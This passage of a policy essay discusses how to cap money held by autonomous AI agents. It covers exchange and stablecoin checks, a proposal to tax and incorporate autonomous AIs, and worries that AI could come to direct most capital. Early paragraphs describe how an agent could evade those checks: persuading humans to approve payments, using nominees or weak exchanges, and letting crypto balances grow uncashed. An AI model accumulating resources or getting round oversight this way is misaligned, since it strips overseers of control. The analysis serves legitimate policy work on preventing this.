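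They suggest that these companies monitor the addresses of known agents and ask for proof, such as a biometric check in a phone app, that a human approved any unusual payment. They also want researchers to study wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and emergency switches that could stop a harmful smart contract.

Besides using exchanges with weak checks, an agent may be able to buy what it wants without converting its stablecoins, as more businesses accept them. It might also persuade a person to approve a payment, just as it might persuade someone to act as a nominee. And exchange checks apply only to money that leaves crypto, so a balance can keep growing as long as the agent doesn't cash it out.

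A stablecoin issuer can see the balance at every address, whereas no single bank can see every account in the ordinary banking system. The issuer could cap each address fairly easily, but it often won't know which addresses the same party controls, so it has the same problem as the regulator looking at 200 accounts.

Marino and Juels concede that the checks they describe, where they work, would make the risks milder. The checks may work better on agents than on human criminals in one respect, because a criminal can spend crypto on many things, while an agent trying to keep running mainly needs computing power. The large companies that sell much of that computing power could check their customers even if the exchanges don't.

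### Giving each AI its own company

Knobel wants to prevent companies with no human behind them. *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the opposite, which is to give each autonomous AI legal personhood and put it in its own company. The paper counts an AI as autonomous if neither its programmers nor the corporation that owns it can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do, a definition that includes ChatGPT.

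The owner would be liable for any harm the AI caused, regardless of fault, unless the owner put the AI in a separate company with no other assets, as most presumably would. The AI would then pay tax on its own income, at a rate that rose with the harm it did. The owner would first measure the harm, for example as the percentage of the AI's statements that were false, and the tax authority would audit the result. Ideally the tax would raise no money, because owners would fix their systems to avoid it.

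Avi-Yonah and colleagues would give the tax to the countries where the AI's users live. An AI's programmers, owner and servers may all be in different countries, and they expect the servers usually to be in a tax haven. Under their rule, moving the servers to the Cayman Islands wouldn't change the tax on sales to Americans. The scheme would also make an aggregate cap easier to enforce, since a regulator could look for an AI's money in one company's accounts.

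Under the proposal, victims could claim only what the AI's company owned, which is the drawback Brakel fears from AI personhood. Avi-Yonah and colleagues themselves compare the arrangement to businesses putting asbestos in separate companies to limit their liability. The law would need to require insurance or minimum capital to protect victims.

Owners could also reduce the tax by moving profits out of the AI's company. Suppose an AI earns $100,000, and the rate is 20% if it is safe and 40% if it is harmful. Making it safe saves the owner $20,000. But if the owner charges the AI's company a licence fee of $95,000, only $5,000 is left to tax, and making the AI safe saves just $1,000. Tax authorities already police such fees between related companies, with mixed success.

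The tax scholar Christina Dimitropoulou objects that treating AI as a separate taxpayer would cost more to administer than it is worth. Avi-Yonah and colleagues answer that personhood would also be useful in other areas of law, and would save legislators from solving each problem separately. Dimitropoulou's objection is stronger for small agents than for one large system like ChatGPT. If 50,000 shops each had to set up a second company for an agent that orders stock, they would file 50,000 extra tax returns, most of them reporting almost no income.

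A tax on measured harm also wouldn't do much to limit accumulation, because an agent that saved $60,000 and told no lies would pay the lowest rate.

### What all agents hold together

Even a perfectly enforced cap on each agent doesn't limit the total that all agents hold. Ten million agents with $3,000 each would control $30 billion, which would be more worrying if most of them ran on one model. A cap on agents' own accounts also doesn't cover the much larger sums that AI systems may manage for people, such as a $5 million fund held by a custodian.

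Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, write that owners of capital in rich countries have historically received 20–40% of national income, and workers the rest. The owners' share stayed fairly stable because capital needs workers. A third hammer isn't much use to somebody with two hands, so as people accumulated more hammers, each one earned less and wages rose. If machines could do all the work, they argue, extra capital would stay useful without workers, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

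Trammell and Patel expect most wealth to end up with people who start rich, save a lot and take suitable risks. The richest 1% of Americans already hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households own. In this scenario humans remain the legal owners while AI systems make the investment decisions. AI systems could therefore direct most of the world's capital even if every agent stayed within its cap and every asset had a named human owner.

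Their main remedy is a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. They also discuss making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. A spending minimum is the reverse of a spending cap, and would do more to prevent accumulation. But the 5% minimum for foundations would make little difference if investments earned several times that.

Any such rule also becomes harder for one country to enforce as growth speeds up. Suppose an investor has equal sums in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all her new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for her to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At 100% a year, it takes at most a year.

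*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no AI seizes power. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a reader who appears to be one of the paper's authors doubts that humans would even keep legal ownership. The commenter argues that rapid change would create new kinds of capital, and that AI systems would know better than people which were worth owning. Governments would also have less need for people as officials and soldiers, so voters might be unable to fix the problem later.

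Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue redistribution should become easier once nobody has to be rewarded for hard work. They also suggest people might keep some political power by being able to cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. The commenter replies that such weapons mostly threaten other people, and would give a government that ran on machines a reason to control its population more tightly. This seems right, and few people would want to live in a democracy that depended on such threats anyway.

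People have long let others manage their money without giving up ownership of it. Most people with a pension don't choose the shares in it, but the law stops the manager from keeping the money, and savers can often move it elsewhere. Human owners would lose their capital to AI systems only if the law let those systems own it, or if the owners could no longer take it back in practice. The right to withdraw protects owners less if every other manager uses the same model, or if owners no longer understand what they own. But that right is easier to protect than a limit on total holdings, and a custodian can enforce it today.

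The scenario also depends on AI doing nearly all human work. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for this was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. AI has advanced quickly since the survey was done in 2023, so its dates may be too late. Whatever the date, regulators could start asking large fund managers each year how much money their software can move without a person's approval.
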